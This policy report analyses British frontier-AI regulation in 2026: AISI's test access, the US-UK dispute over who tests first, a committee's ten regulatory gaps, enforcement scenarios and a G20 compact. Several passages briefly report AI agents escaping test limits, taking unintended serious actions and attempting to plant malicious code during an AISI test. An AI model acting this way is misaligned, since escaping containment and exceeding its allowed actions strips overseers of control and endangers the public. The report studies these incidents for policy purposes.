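Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, Washington loses useful work when it keeps AISI away. Developers lose some too, since Anthropic has changed its defences in response to government testers' findings.

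Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, took the opposite view. He called the decision "just the start of what is to come" and called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than another two years "unserious". He thought Washington increasingly saw its lead in AI as a security asset and might see a British-led network of testing institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

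The events of the autumn fit McBride's view a little better. AISI's skill did not stop the White House from making the request or Anthropic from withholding its model. It may have helped Narayan to win back access, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes in Washington. That skill also comes from having tested so many new models, and a year of late access would leave AISI's methods and staff less prepared for the next one. The institute was already under strain in September, when Koopman reported that several employees had been signed off work with stress.

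AISI's expertise is probably most valuable to the companies. It gives them a reason to ask the White House for permission to share a model, which helps Britain more than a reason to defy it would. But when the administration objects, a developer has much more to lose in Washington than in London.

Other allies are no better placed. The European Union has a law on frontier models and a much larger market than Britain, but its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

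### Who should test first?

The American government has a reasonable claim to review models first. It has jurisdiction over the companies that develop them, and its agencies and businesses are obvious targets for anyone who misuses them. A model that can break into computer networks is also worth stealing, and each additional group that handles it before release adds some risk. The Bletchley text and the Seoul commitments gave the home government the clearest role in testing, so Britain has little basis to say Washington broke an agreement.

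Some American arguments are weaker. Trump has complained that "globalist" organisations should not interfere with American models, according to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. But AISI cannot make a developer change or delay anything. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might see American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship". His remark has no bearing on whether AISI can be trusted with a model, but it does show how easily testing could become part of the wider trade dispute, alongside online safety and the digital services tax.

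Theft is a real risk, but keeping a model from a few dozen British testers does little to reduce it, because the risk lies mostly with the companies that develop the models. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that the companies' own security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

Britain's best argument is that it faces the same danger. British banks and hospitals use much of the same software as American ones, so a model that finds flaws in it threatens both countries from the day it is released. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said of such dangers that "no country can tackle them alone". The case for independent checking is also stronger than it was in 2024, because the American centre now reportedly answers informally to a White House that wants American companies to lead the world. A second government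 could catch what the first missed or preferred not to publicise. AISI has a conflict of interest too, but a different one, because it depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests.

These claims conflict less than the September request suggests. The US can have its full 30 days without making Britain wait, because two groups can test the same model at once. The two institutes worked together on testing Claude and o1 in 2024. If Washington was worried about one especially dangerous ability, it could ask for a few days' head start on testing that ability while AISI began testing the others. Starting together would also help the institutes find more flaws while the developer still had time to fix them. Washington would give up only the period when it alone knew what a new model could do, though some American officials may value that more than the extra testing.

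## Autumn 2026: the case for a British frontier AI law and the problem of enforcing it

While the British and American governments argued over who should test new models first, British politicians returned to the question of whether developers should have to let Britain test their models. Labour had put off that question in 2025.

### A lapsed plan and a rejected ban

In September 2026 the Guardian reported that Keir Starmer's government had planned to make testing compulsory, but that the plan had lapsed. No such bill reached Parliament. The story fits Computing's report of February 2025 that the postponed AI bill would have required companies to give AISI their models. It also suggests that ministers thought Parliament could impose such a duty. They had still not said publicly what they would do if an American company refused.

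Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, went much further with a bill to ban superintelligence. Ministers rejected it, and a backbencher's bill rarely becomes law without the government's support. Even if it passed, a British ban would restrain Google DeepMind's researchers in London but not those in California, nor any of the company's American and Chinese competitors. A ban would also need a test for whether a model is superintelligent, and researchers do not agree on one.

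Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which made a more conventional call on 14 September for a dedicated AI law that would put responsibility on whoever is best placed to prevent a harm, often the developer. The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and access to redress. These are close to the subjects that Peter Kyle took away from AISI in 2025, so a law written to address them could leave pre-release testing unchanged.

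Other supporters of an AI law wanted different measures. In a Lords debate in June, according to Hansard, peers heard proposals for companies to appoint AI responsible officers and for labels that would help artists and writers whose work had been used without payment. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was also struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

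### What ministers promised

Events over the summer made it harder to keep putting off a frontier AI law. On 4 September the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, about OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test in July. It asked about reporting such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were enough.

Three days later Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about several cases, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, in which AI agents had taken serious actions that their operators did not intend. Narayan added that, in AISI's tests, the length of hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

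Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to Narayan about regulation on 16 September. Narayan (2026) replied a week later, denying having sent cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject and enclosing a newspaper article instead. The government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Narayan was firmer on 12 October, the day after the Telegraph reported that Washington had withdrawn its request to developers. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in a speech at Imperial College London, and promised to use every power the government had. But Narayan did not say where legislation was necessary, and added in the next line that ministers would not "look to law alone".

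Narayan compared AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833. Earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so the Factory Act of 1833 provided for four inspectors. Narayan used this history to argue, correctly, that expertise matters as well as law. The Act also gave the inspectors the right to enter any working mill, whereas AISI, which has over a hundred technical experts by Narayan's count, has no right of entry.

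### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. It then questioned the companies, and after them AISI and government officials. "We cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control," Byrne said afterwards.

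The committee agreed its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), four weeks later and published it on 18 November. Its members come from the Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat parties. The report names ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety and recommends closing all of them. The right-hand column of this table illustrates each gap with an example from the past three years.

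| Gap | What it has meant in practice |
|---|---|
| 1. No definition of acceptable harms and risks | AISI's tests have no pass mark, and under the Seoul commitments each company sets its own thresholds |
| 2. No statutory power to get access to models | Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | AISI could not check Anthropic's figures on Mythos 5.1 before release |
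| 4. Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company | OpenAI's agents escaped a test before any customer was involved |
| 5. No duty to produce safety evidence before release | A developer decides for itself what evidence is enough |
| 6. No mandatory incident reporting | Ministers learn of many incidents only if a company discloses them |
| 7. No power to restrict or halt deployment | Asked in January what could stop a dangerous release, Narayan named no such power |
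| 8. Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | Developers can pass legal risk to the organisations that use their models |
| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | MPs relied on former employees for an inside view of the companies |

The first gap affects most of the others. A minister with the power to stop a dangerous model still needs to know what level of danger justifies using it. Rough describes continuing disagreement about what risks AI poses, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that the government must make these decisions and answer to Parliament for them. That is a sensible division of work, since AISI can measure how often a model breaks into a network but has no special authority to say how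 much risk the public should bear.

The committee doubts that any single law could close all ten gaps. It suggests five approaches that would work together: targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international agreement. A general duty would cover dangers that Parliament did not foresee, but it is vague. Courts also usually apply such duties after something has gone wrong, so it would not replace a test before release.

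#### Access to models

According to the committee, voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the public authorities disagree about safety. Guaranteeing each would require a legal power.

A law requiring access to models would first have to define "access". A power limited to sending prompts, as in the 2024 tests of Claude and o1, would be easier for companies to accept than one that made them hand over a model's parameters, and it would create less risk of theft. But a company that obeys reluctantly will provide only what the law lists, so the law would also need to explicitly require access to early versions of the model and details of its safeguards.

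The law would also have to specify when developers must provide access. A right to see a model "before release" could mean the evening before. Developers increasingly release models to selected partners before the public, so the law would have to say which release counts. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations at first, so a duty triggered by release in Britain would not have applied at that stage.

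#### Incident reporting

This is the least burdensome of the three powers for developers and the easiest to enforce. A developer does not have to postpone a product or show anyone its model. California and the European Union already require similar reports, so a company could often send Britain a copy of a report it had already written.

The main difficulty is defining an incident. A law that covered only actual harm would have missed one of the most informative cases of the year, the failed attempt to plant malicious code during AISI's July test. But officials would be overwhelmed by trivial reports if the law covered every unexpected action. Aviation regulators have long dealt with a similar problem by asking for reports of serious near misses as well as accidents. The reporting rule should also apply to AISI, because outside testers can cause incidents too.

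#### Power to stop a release

A power to halt deployment is the most drastic of the three. Without it, access would achieve much less, because a developer could release a model whatever AISI found.

A power to pause a release would have to work quickly, because a developer may plan to launch within days. One workable design would let a minister, on AISI's advice, impose a short pause, with a court deciding whether to extend it. The developer could then challenge the evidence, with any secret material heard in a closed hearing. Ministers would be under great pressure, since they would have to either keep a popular product from British businesses or answer for the consequences of letting it through.

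The power would also work only on closed models in Britain. If an American company released a dangerous model everywhere else, criminals abroad could use it against British banks the same day. The power would therefore matter mostly as a way to make a company reconsider its worldwide release.

#### The government's answer so far

The government normally has two months to reply to such a report, which in this case means mid-January 2027. The nearest thing to an answer came on 30 November, when Byrne questioned Andy Burnham at a committee hearing. According to the transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister set out four principles:

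- humans should keep control of AI at every level and be able to intervene
- developers should be open about risks and report incidents rapidly
- independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside the companies
- policy should try to get the most benefit from AI while reducing the dangers.

Burnham had received a letter from AISI the day before, warning that companies were using AI to build their next models and that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the institute stressed how uncertain this was. Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

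The second and third principles match quite closely the gaps the committee identified in incident reporting and independent verification. The first could support a power to stop a release, but Burnham did not propose one or promise a British statute. He called the principles the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the principles, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work. Burnham replied that the principles drew on conversations with the companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry were asking for intervention.

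An industry that says it wants rules is easier to regulate, but a company can support independent checking in principle and still object when a particular test delays one of its models. A British law would have to work despite such objections.

### If an American developer refused

Suppose Parliament passes a law that requires developers to give AISI any new frontier model 30 days before releasing it in Britain. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue, as under the Online Safety Act. An American developer announces a model and declines to give it to AISI.

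#### What Britain could act against

Britain would have three kinds of connection to the company, and none of them is quite what it needs.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in London, where a British regulator could serve legal notices and courts could seize money and property. But the London company is usually a subsidiary that does not control the model, so the law would have to apply to the whole corporate group. Parliament could also make senior managers criminally liable, as it did in the Online Safety Act for some failures to provide information. However, prosecuting a manager in London for a decision made in San Francisco would be unfair and would encourage companies to keep senior people out of Britain. By contrast, many of the people who build Google DeepMind's models work in London. It would therefore be the easiest company to regulate, but would also have the most reason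 to complain that the law punished it for being there.

Sales to British customers give Britain a broader claim to jurisdiction. Many laws apply to foreign companies that sell to people in Britain. Such sales are the most natural basis for a frontier AI law, and relying on them would let Britain set conditions for future sales.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google run large data centres in Britain, and the government could order those companies to stop supplying a model to British customers after its release. It could not find the model in those data centres beforehand, because a developer has no need to put an unreleased model in any of them.

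#### What the developer would do

The company's choice depends largely on money. To illustrate the problem with invented figures, suppose it earns £30 billion a year worldwide, of which £1.2 billion (4%) comes from Britain, and that a new model brings in a quarter of sales once released.

| Developer's choice | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Delay the release everywhere by 30 days | Up to £625 million in sales |
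| Release on time elsewhere and 30 days later in Britain | Up to £25 million in sales |
| Keep the model out of Britain | Up to £25 million in sales a month |
| Release in Britain without a test | A fine of up to £3 billion |

The real losses would be smaller, because many customers would keep paying for the previous model. Even so, the second choice would cost one twenty-fifth as much as the first, so the developer would probably obey the law by launching late in Britain. AISI would then test a model that Americans had been using for a month, and any flaw it found would already be available to attackers everywhere else.

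If the company is already waiting 30 days for the American review and AISI could test during the same 30 days, the British law would add no delay and require only some of the company's staff time. The burden of a British testing law therefore depends on whether Washington lets both governments test at once, and Britain cannot decide that by statute.

#### Fines

If the company released the model in Britain without a test, the regulator could fine it £3 billion, equal to two and a half years of its British sales. The fine would be hard to collect because American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines, and many states' laws on recognising foreign judgments exclude fines and penalties. Ofcom has already had this problem with 4chan.

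A large developer is more exposed than 4chan because it has British customers. A court could order those customers to pay the regulator what they owe the developer, about £100 million a month in this example. But that works only while the developer keeps serving them. A smaller penalty could therefore be more effective than the maximum, because a developer might pay a £100 million fine to keep the market but would have little reason to stay if it faced 30 months of confiscated revenue.

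#### A ban on sale

The next step would be to ban the new model in Britain. A court can block a website fairly simply by ordering a few large internet providers to cut off access, but a frontier model is harder to block. A British law firm, for example, may use a document tool that sends requests to a cloud service in Virginia, which passes them on to the model. Internet providers cannot easily pick out those requests, so the regulator would also have to give orders to cloud companies and software suppliers.

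Some individuals would still evade the ban, but most businesses would comply. They would lose little at first, because their older models would still work, as they did in June, and they could buy from a competitor that had accepted the test. If the gap stayed as it was in early December, then after about three months they could download an open-weight model about as good as the one they were missing. They would lose much more if all the American developers refused the test together, or if the banned model was unusually good at something important, such as finding flaws in software.

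British ministers would also be imposing this loss themselves, whereas in June they could blame Washington. A minister who banned a model would have to explain to businesses why their foreign competitors could use it.

#### Washington's response

The American government could open a trade investigation under Section 301, refuse visas to British officials, or again ask developers to withhold models from AISI. A measured response might resemble that of 2021, when the Biden administration prepared 25% tariffs on about $887 million of British goods over the digital services tax, then suspended them while countries negotiated. The duty would have come to about $220 million a year, which is painful for the exporters concerned but small for the British economy. Trump has threatened far larger tariffs over the same tax, so the earlier case is a poor guide to what his administration would do.

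The developer might also be refusing because the US Commerce Department had made it illegal to share the model. A British fine would then punish the company for obeying American law. Parliament would probably have to allow that as a defence, and AISI would not get access to the model.

In September 2026 the White House made a request rather than issuing an order. A British legal duty would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a respectable reason to refuse, or at least to ask for a formal order. American officials would then have had to find a legal basis for the order and defend it in public, as they had to in June. They might well have done so, but it is harder to issue an order against an ally than to make a private request. That added difficulty may be the main benefit of a British access law.

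### How developers have responded to other laws

The example assumes that a developer might leave a market to avoid a rule. Experience in Europe and the United States suggests that companies do this less often than they imply, and that the rules that cause delays are often not about AI safety.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The strictest duties cover models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it and can order a developer to restrict or withdraw it.

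OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply with the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the part on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but is still bound by the Act. Signing is easier for most companies because it gives them an agreed way to show that they are following the law.

California and New York have passed lighter laws. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they assessed a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act began as a tougher bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it close to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

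| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the government demand access to a model? | Yes, to check compliance or investigate serious risks | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Can officials stop or withdraw a model? | Yes | No | No |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

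None of these laws requires a government test before every release. The European power comes closest, but the Commission uses it to investigate particular concerns. The power has not made access quick either, since the EU's testers got access to Mythos 5 well after AISI did.

Some companies have released AI products late in Europe or withheld them. Anthropic opened its Claude website to the public in Britain in July 2023 but in the EU only in May 2024. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in Europe at the end of February 2025. Meta has withheld some of its open-weight image-processing models from users based in the EU, and has complained that the regulatory environment there is unpredictable.

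All these decisions came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. Data protection law was the more immediate problem for Meta, which wanted to train on Europeans' posts. The Sora delay is especially hard to blame on the AI Act, because it also affected Britain, which had no such law. The Claude delay is better evidence against the Act. Britain got Claude ten months before the EU, perhaps because a smaller country looked like an easier place to start.

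The US government caused the best-documented delays for European users in 2026, including those to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Once Anthropic was free to bring Fable 5 back, it did so worldwide, even though the EU's duties had been in force for eleven months.

California is less of a test, because the main developers have their headquarters there and could hardly stop selling at home. Complying with its law also costs little. Companies and investors have opposed state laws mainly through politics. Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the New York law, as its first target. Anthropic endorsed California's law. A British minister should expect heavy lobbying and disagreement among the companies.

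### Three ways to write British rules

Britain could follow American practice, adopt rules close to the EU's, or write a statute of its own.

Following American practice would offend Washington least, but that practice is unsettled. In less than two years the federal government has dropped Biden's reporting duty and begun reviewing new models itself. A British law that copied the federal system in January 2025 would have been out of date by June 2026. The federal review also serves American agencies. If Britain copied its form, with developers sharing models by agreement, it would have roughly what AISI has now.

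The state laws are a better model. A British version of California's law would require published safety frameworks and incident reports, both of which developers already produce. Washington would struggle to call it an attack on American companies when American states have the same rules, although the Trump administration dislikes those too. The law would partly address gaps 3, 5, 6 and 10 on the committee's list, but it would not give AISI access to any models.

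Rules close to the EU's would go further. Britain would gain powers to demand access and withdraw a model, and companies could comply without building a separate system. A developer threatening to leave both markets would stand to lose far more than one threatening to leave only Britain. The drawbacks are political. Britain would be copying rules it has no vote on, and would have to decide whether to follow each time the EU changed them. It would also be siding with the EU, which Vance criticised in Paris, while trying to settle its own trade disputes with Washington.

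The EU wrote its AI Act mainly to supervise models that companies put on the market, whereas AISI's strength is in finding problems before release. If Britain adopted the whole European system, it would take on a great deal of paperwork and get only part of what it wants.

A separate British statute could require pre-release testing directly. It is the only one of the three options that would fully close the second gap, but also the only one not backed by a larger market. Patrick Vallance's objection to rules unique to one country applies most strongly to this option.

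| Course | What Britain would gain | What it would still lack | Likely American reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| American federal practice | Little beyond the present arrangement | Any right of access | None |
| A law like California's | Incident reports and published safety plans | Access and a power to stop a release | Mild |
| Rules close to the EU's | The above, plus access for investigations and a power to withdraw models | Routine tests before release | Strong |
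| A separate testing statute | A legal right to test before release in Britain | A way to enforce it if Washington objects | Strongest |

Britain could copy California's rules on incidents and transparency, where a different British rule would add cost without adding safety, and write its own rule only on access. The access duty could then be narrow, applying only to the most capable models from a few developers and using the same 30 days that the Americans use. A developer would find it hard to argue that such a law justified leaving Britain. The remaining dispute would be with the American government, and ministers would have to negotiate a settlement with or without a statute.

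### The objections to a British law

Britain has about 15% of the EU's population, so a developer loses less by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU. This is a good argument against requiring developers to redesign their models or delay them worldwide, but a much weaker one against demands that are easy to meet. A company with £1.2 billion of British sales will not abandon them to avoid a test that runs alongside an American one. X changed Grok for Britain when the change was easy to make.

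Ministers also worry that a frontier AI law would deter investment, but the stalled projects of 2026 are poor evidence of that. A data centre can serve customers in other countries, and its owner cares mainly about power, land and planning permission. But a law that exposed London research staff to prosecution could persuade a company to hire elsewhere, which is a good reason to leave such penalties out.

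The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee answers the economic objection by arguing that the economic case favours a law, because people and companies will not adopt AI they do not trust. It says recent incidents have already damaged that trust. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add up to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, equal to as much as £38 billion of extra output each year. It also thinks Britain could export its expertise in testing AI.

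The argument is reasonable, but the £38 billion estimate does little to support it because it covers the benefits of AI, not the benefits of regulating it. British businesses have been adopting AI quickly without a safety law, and nobody has measured how many more would adopt it if there were one.

The objection ministers should take most seriously is that a law could end the companies' voluntary cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has done well by keeping the companies' goodwill and attracting experts who could earn more elsewhere. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that the institute is treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. A company's engineers may speak freely to testers who help them fix a model, but they will probably consult lawyers first if the same testers can get the model banned.

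Parliament could reduce this problem by giving the powers to a separate regulator, which would step in only if a company refused access or ignored a serious finding. AISI would go on testing. British financial regulation already works partly in this way. Supervisors have legal powers to demand information from banks, but much of the time they ask informally, and the banks answer because they know about those powers. The comparison is imperfect, since a bank needs a British licence and an American AI developer does not.

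Keeping the present system also has drawbacks. Goodwill did not get AISI access to Mythos 5.1, and every improvement since then has depended on a decision in Washington or San Francisco. The committee wants to protect voluntary cooperation and add legal powers to it. The two can probably coexist if the powers are narrow and ministers seldom use them. If ministers fine a developer in the first year, AISI may lose voluntary access that the law cannot replace.

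Open-weight models are harder to regulate under any of these proposals. Narayan told the audience at Imperial College that capable, openly distributed models make it "impossible to be an isolated island". A British law could forbid a company with British sales from publishing a model's parameters before the model is tested, but it could do almost nothing about a Chinese laboratory with no office, customers or bank account in Britain.

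## September to December 2026: seeking common rules through the G20

A frontier AI law would be much easier for Britain to enforce if other countries had the same rules. In September 2026 Andy Burnham's government began seeking such rules through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It includes the United States and China, where most frontier developers have their headquarters.

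### Why Burnham turned to the G20

Burnham did not come to office with this plan. Shortly before the change of prime minister, Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was "not a priority" for Burnham, even though the American order of June had alarmed people in other middle-sized countries.

In September, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons about Anthropic's decision to withhold a model from AISI. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had just put the chance that AI could wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Later that month he told reporters that warnings from people who knew the technology had made him think again, though he did not want to become a "doom-monger".

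Starmer's government had already looked for partners. In April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Those countries could usefully share testing methods, but their agreements would not bind OpenAI or Anthropic in the United States. A G20 agreement might bind both companies there if the United States joined it.

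Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This approach may also appeal to ministers because it gives them a respectable reason to put off a bill that Labour promised in 2024, possibly until 2028. The reason is real, but it would be more convincing if ministers were also consulting on the British part of the law.

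### From New York to the "Manchester Compact"

Burnham made his offer on the eve of the UN General Assembly in New York. He called Britain "uniquely positioned" to lead because of its relations with the European Union, the United States and China, and said AISI's expertise could help the country act as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). In his speech to the assembly on 22 September, he presented Britain as a possible bridge between countries (Carter, *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US*, 2026). He also argued that governments, not technology companies, should make the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, 2026).

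Britain had more at stake than an honest broker usually does. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham announced on the same trip that Britain was building an AI defence partnership with the United States. This gave Chinese officials a reason to doubt his neutrality. The White House did not treat AISI as a neutral expert either when it asked to review new models first.

AISI's role is to supply the technical detail. It published a paper on technical standards in October, and on 29 November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister about the growing risks. The government published their letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

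The letter is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. The directors wrote that this "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also found "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

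AISI's best evidence is still the growing length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete on its own. By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate of how long this length takes to double from eight months to under five, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). This is good evidence of rapid progress in hacking, but it does not show how close AI is to improving itself without people, which also depends on its ability to choose research questions and judge results.

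On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until then to act. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow more than fivefold between his announcement and the summit.

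The letter strengthened Burnham's case for the plan, which he had announced two months earlier. A cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before the letter had probably done more to get the public's attention. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, although investigators had not finished their work.

### What the four guardrails would require

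The compact would rest on the four principles that Burnham gave MPs. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes them as "guardrails". The government has not turned them into duties, so the middle column of this table is an interpretation.

| Guardrail | What an American developer might have to do | What Britain can rely on now |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Monitor its models, including those that only its own staff use, and show that it can stop them | Whatever the developer chooses to show AISI |
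| Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | Report serious incidents by a deadline and publish what it knows about dangerous abilities | Voluntary reports, and what American states or the EU require |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks | Give outsiders access to models, safeguards and internal safety work | Voluntary testing by AISI |
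| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Screen customers for the most dangerous models, block harmful uses and protect the models from theft | The company's own safeguards, and British law against people who misuse AI |

The first guardrail addresses AISI's letter most directly, and it would be the hardest to apply. If a company uses an unreleased model to build the next one, the danger can arise months before anyone asks AISI for a test. Checking compliance would require the company to let outsiders see how it does its research, which is far more intrusive than testing a nearly finished product.

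The second is probably the easiest to agree on, but members would argue about who receives the reports. The G20 includes China and Russia, and no American administration would let a company send Russia an account of how its best hacking model escaped a test. A workable version would need at least two levels of reporting, with general warnings for every member and technical details for a few trusted governments.

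The effect of the third guardrail depends on how the word "independent" is read. If it is read loosely, the auditors that American companies have agreed to hire would satisfy the compact, and AISI would gain nothing. Britain would benefit only if the text mentioned government testers, or at least testers whom the company does not choose.

The fourth is the vaguest. It could also set Britain against China, the source of many open-weight models.

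### What Burnham could ask for but not order

Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI in the following days. He asked Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were about the pace of progress, and what governments should do.

The questions were sensible, but the prime minister had no legal power to demand answers or check them against the companies' records. He also asked AI companies in general to be transparent and to work with AISI on the new standards, and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The Prime Minister's Office reported no promises from the companies in return, not even to send AISI their next models.

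On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its research on more capable AI. These steps go further towards the first guardrail than anything Britain could have required. Nothing suggests that Burnham's call led to them, and Anthropic can drop them at any time.

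Burnham had more power over organisations in Britain. The government plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that will require essential services, including hospitals and energy suppliers, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital would have to meet that deadline after a serious AI-assisted attack, but the developer of the model the attackers used would apparently have no similar duty.

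### The American position

President Trump's statements about AI do not form a consistent policy. In September he called warnings that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" and said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted the latter position even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. By early October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026).

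His tone softened in early November, when he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported, although he accepted that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

The administration has reviewed new models before release, restricted two of Anthropic's and signed an accord with the leading companies, so it accepts some oversight of AI, but it wants that oversight to be American and flexible. Burnham may therefore find it easier to get Trump to endorse the word "guardrails" than to get him to accept any role for foreign testers.

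The United States also used its G20 presidency to promote a different approach. At a meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September, ministers agreed the "Carolina principles" for new technologies. These encourage governments to fund research and help companies bring products to market. They recommend using each sector's existing rules where appropriate and adding new regulation only for novel problems, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had signed the June order, said that getting all 20 countries to agree took "an enormous amount of work".

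Britain agreed to these principles three weeks before Burnham made his offer. American negotiators can now quote them against a new set of AI rules. British negotiators can reply that the principles leave some room for rules on novel problems, and that AI capable of improving itself is clearly a novel problem.

Politico reported on 4 December that the Americans had reservations about the compact. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of the Politico report, Britain would also have to deal with China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable.

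China would be difficult for other reasons. At Chapel Hill its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, supported the United Nations as the main channel for setting AI standards and called for open-source development, according to the Chinese financial news service Yicai. China can therefore support global rules in general and still object to a British text that it had little part in writing, especially one that restricted open-weight models. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the United States and China as moving further apart even before Burnham made his offer.

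### How much a common rule would help

A shared rule would make it harder for a developer to punish Britain by leaving. The hypothetical developer in the earlier example makes 4% of its sales in Britain and would lose up to £25 million by keeping a new model out of the country for 30 days. If Britain and like-minded countries together accounted for 30% of its sales, keeping the model out of all of them would cost it about £190 million. Washington would also find it harder to single out Britain for a tariff.

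Even so, that is much less than the £625 million cost of a delay everywhere. If the United States stayed out, the developer would still launch at home first and in the other countries a month later. Those countries' testers would have more bargaining power than AISI has alone, but only American participation would let them see the model before Americans began to use it.

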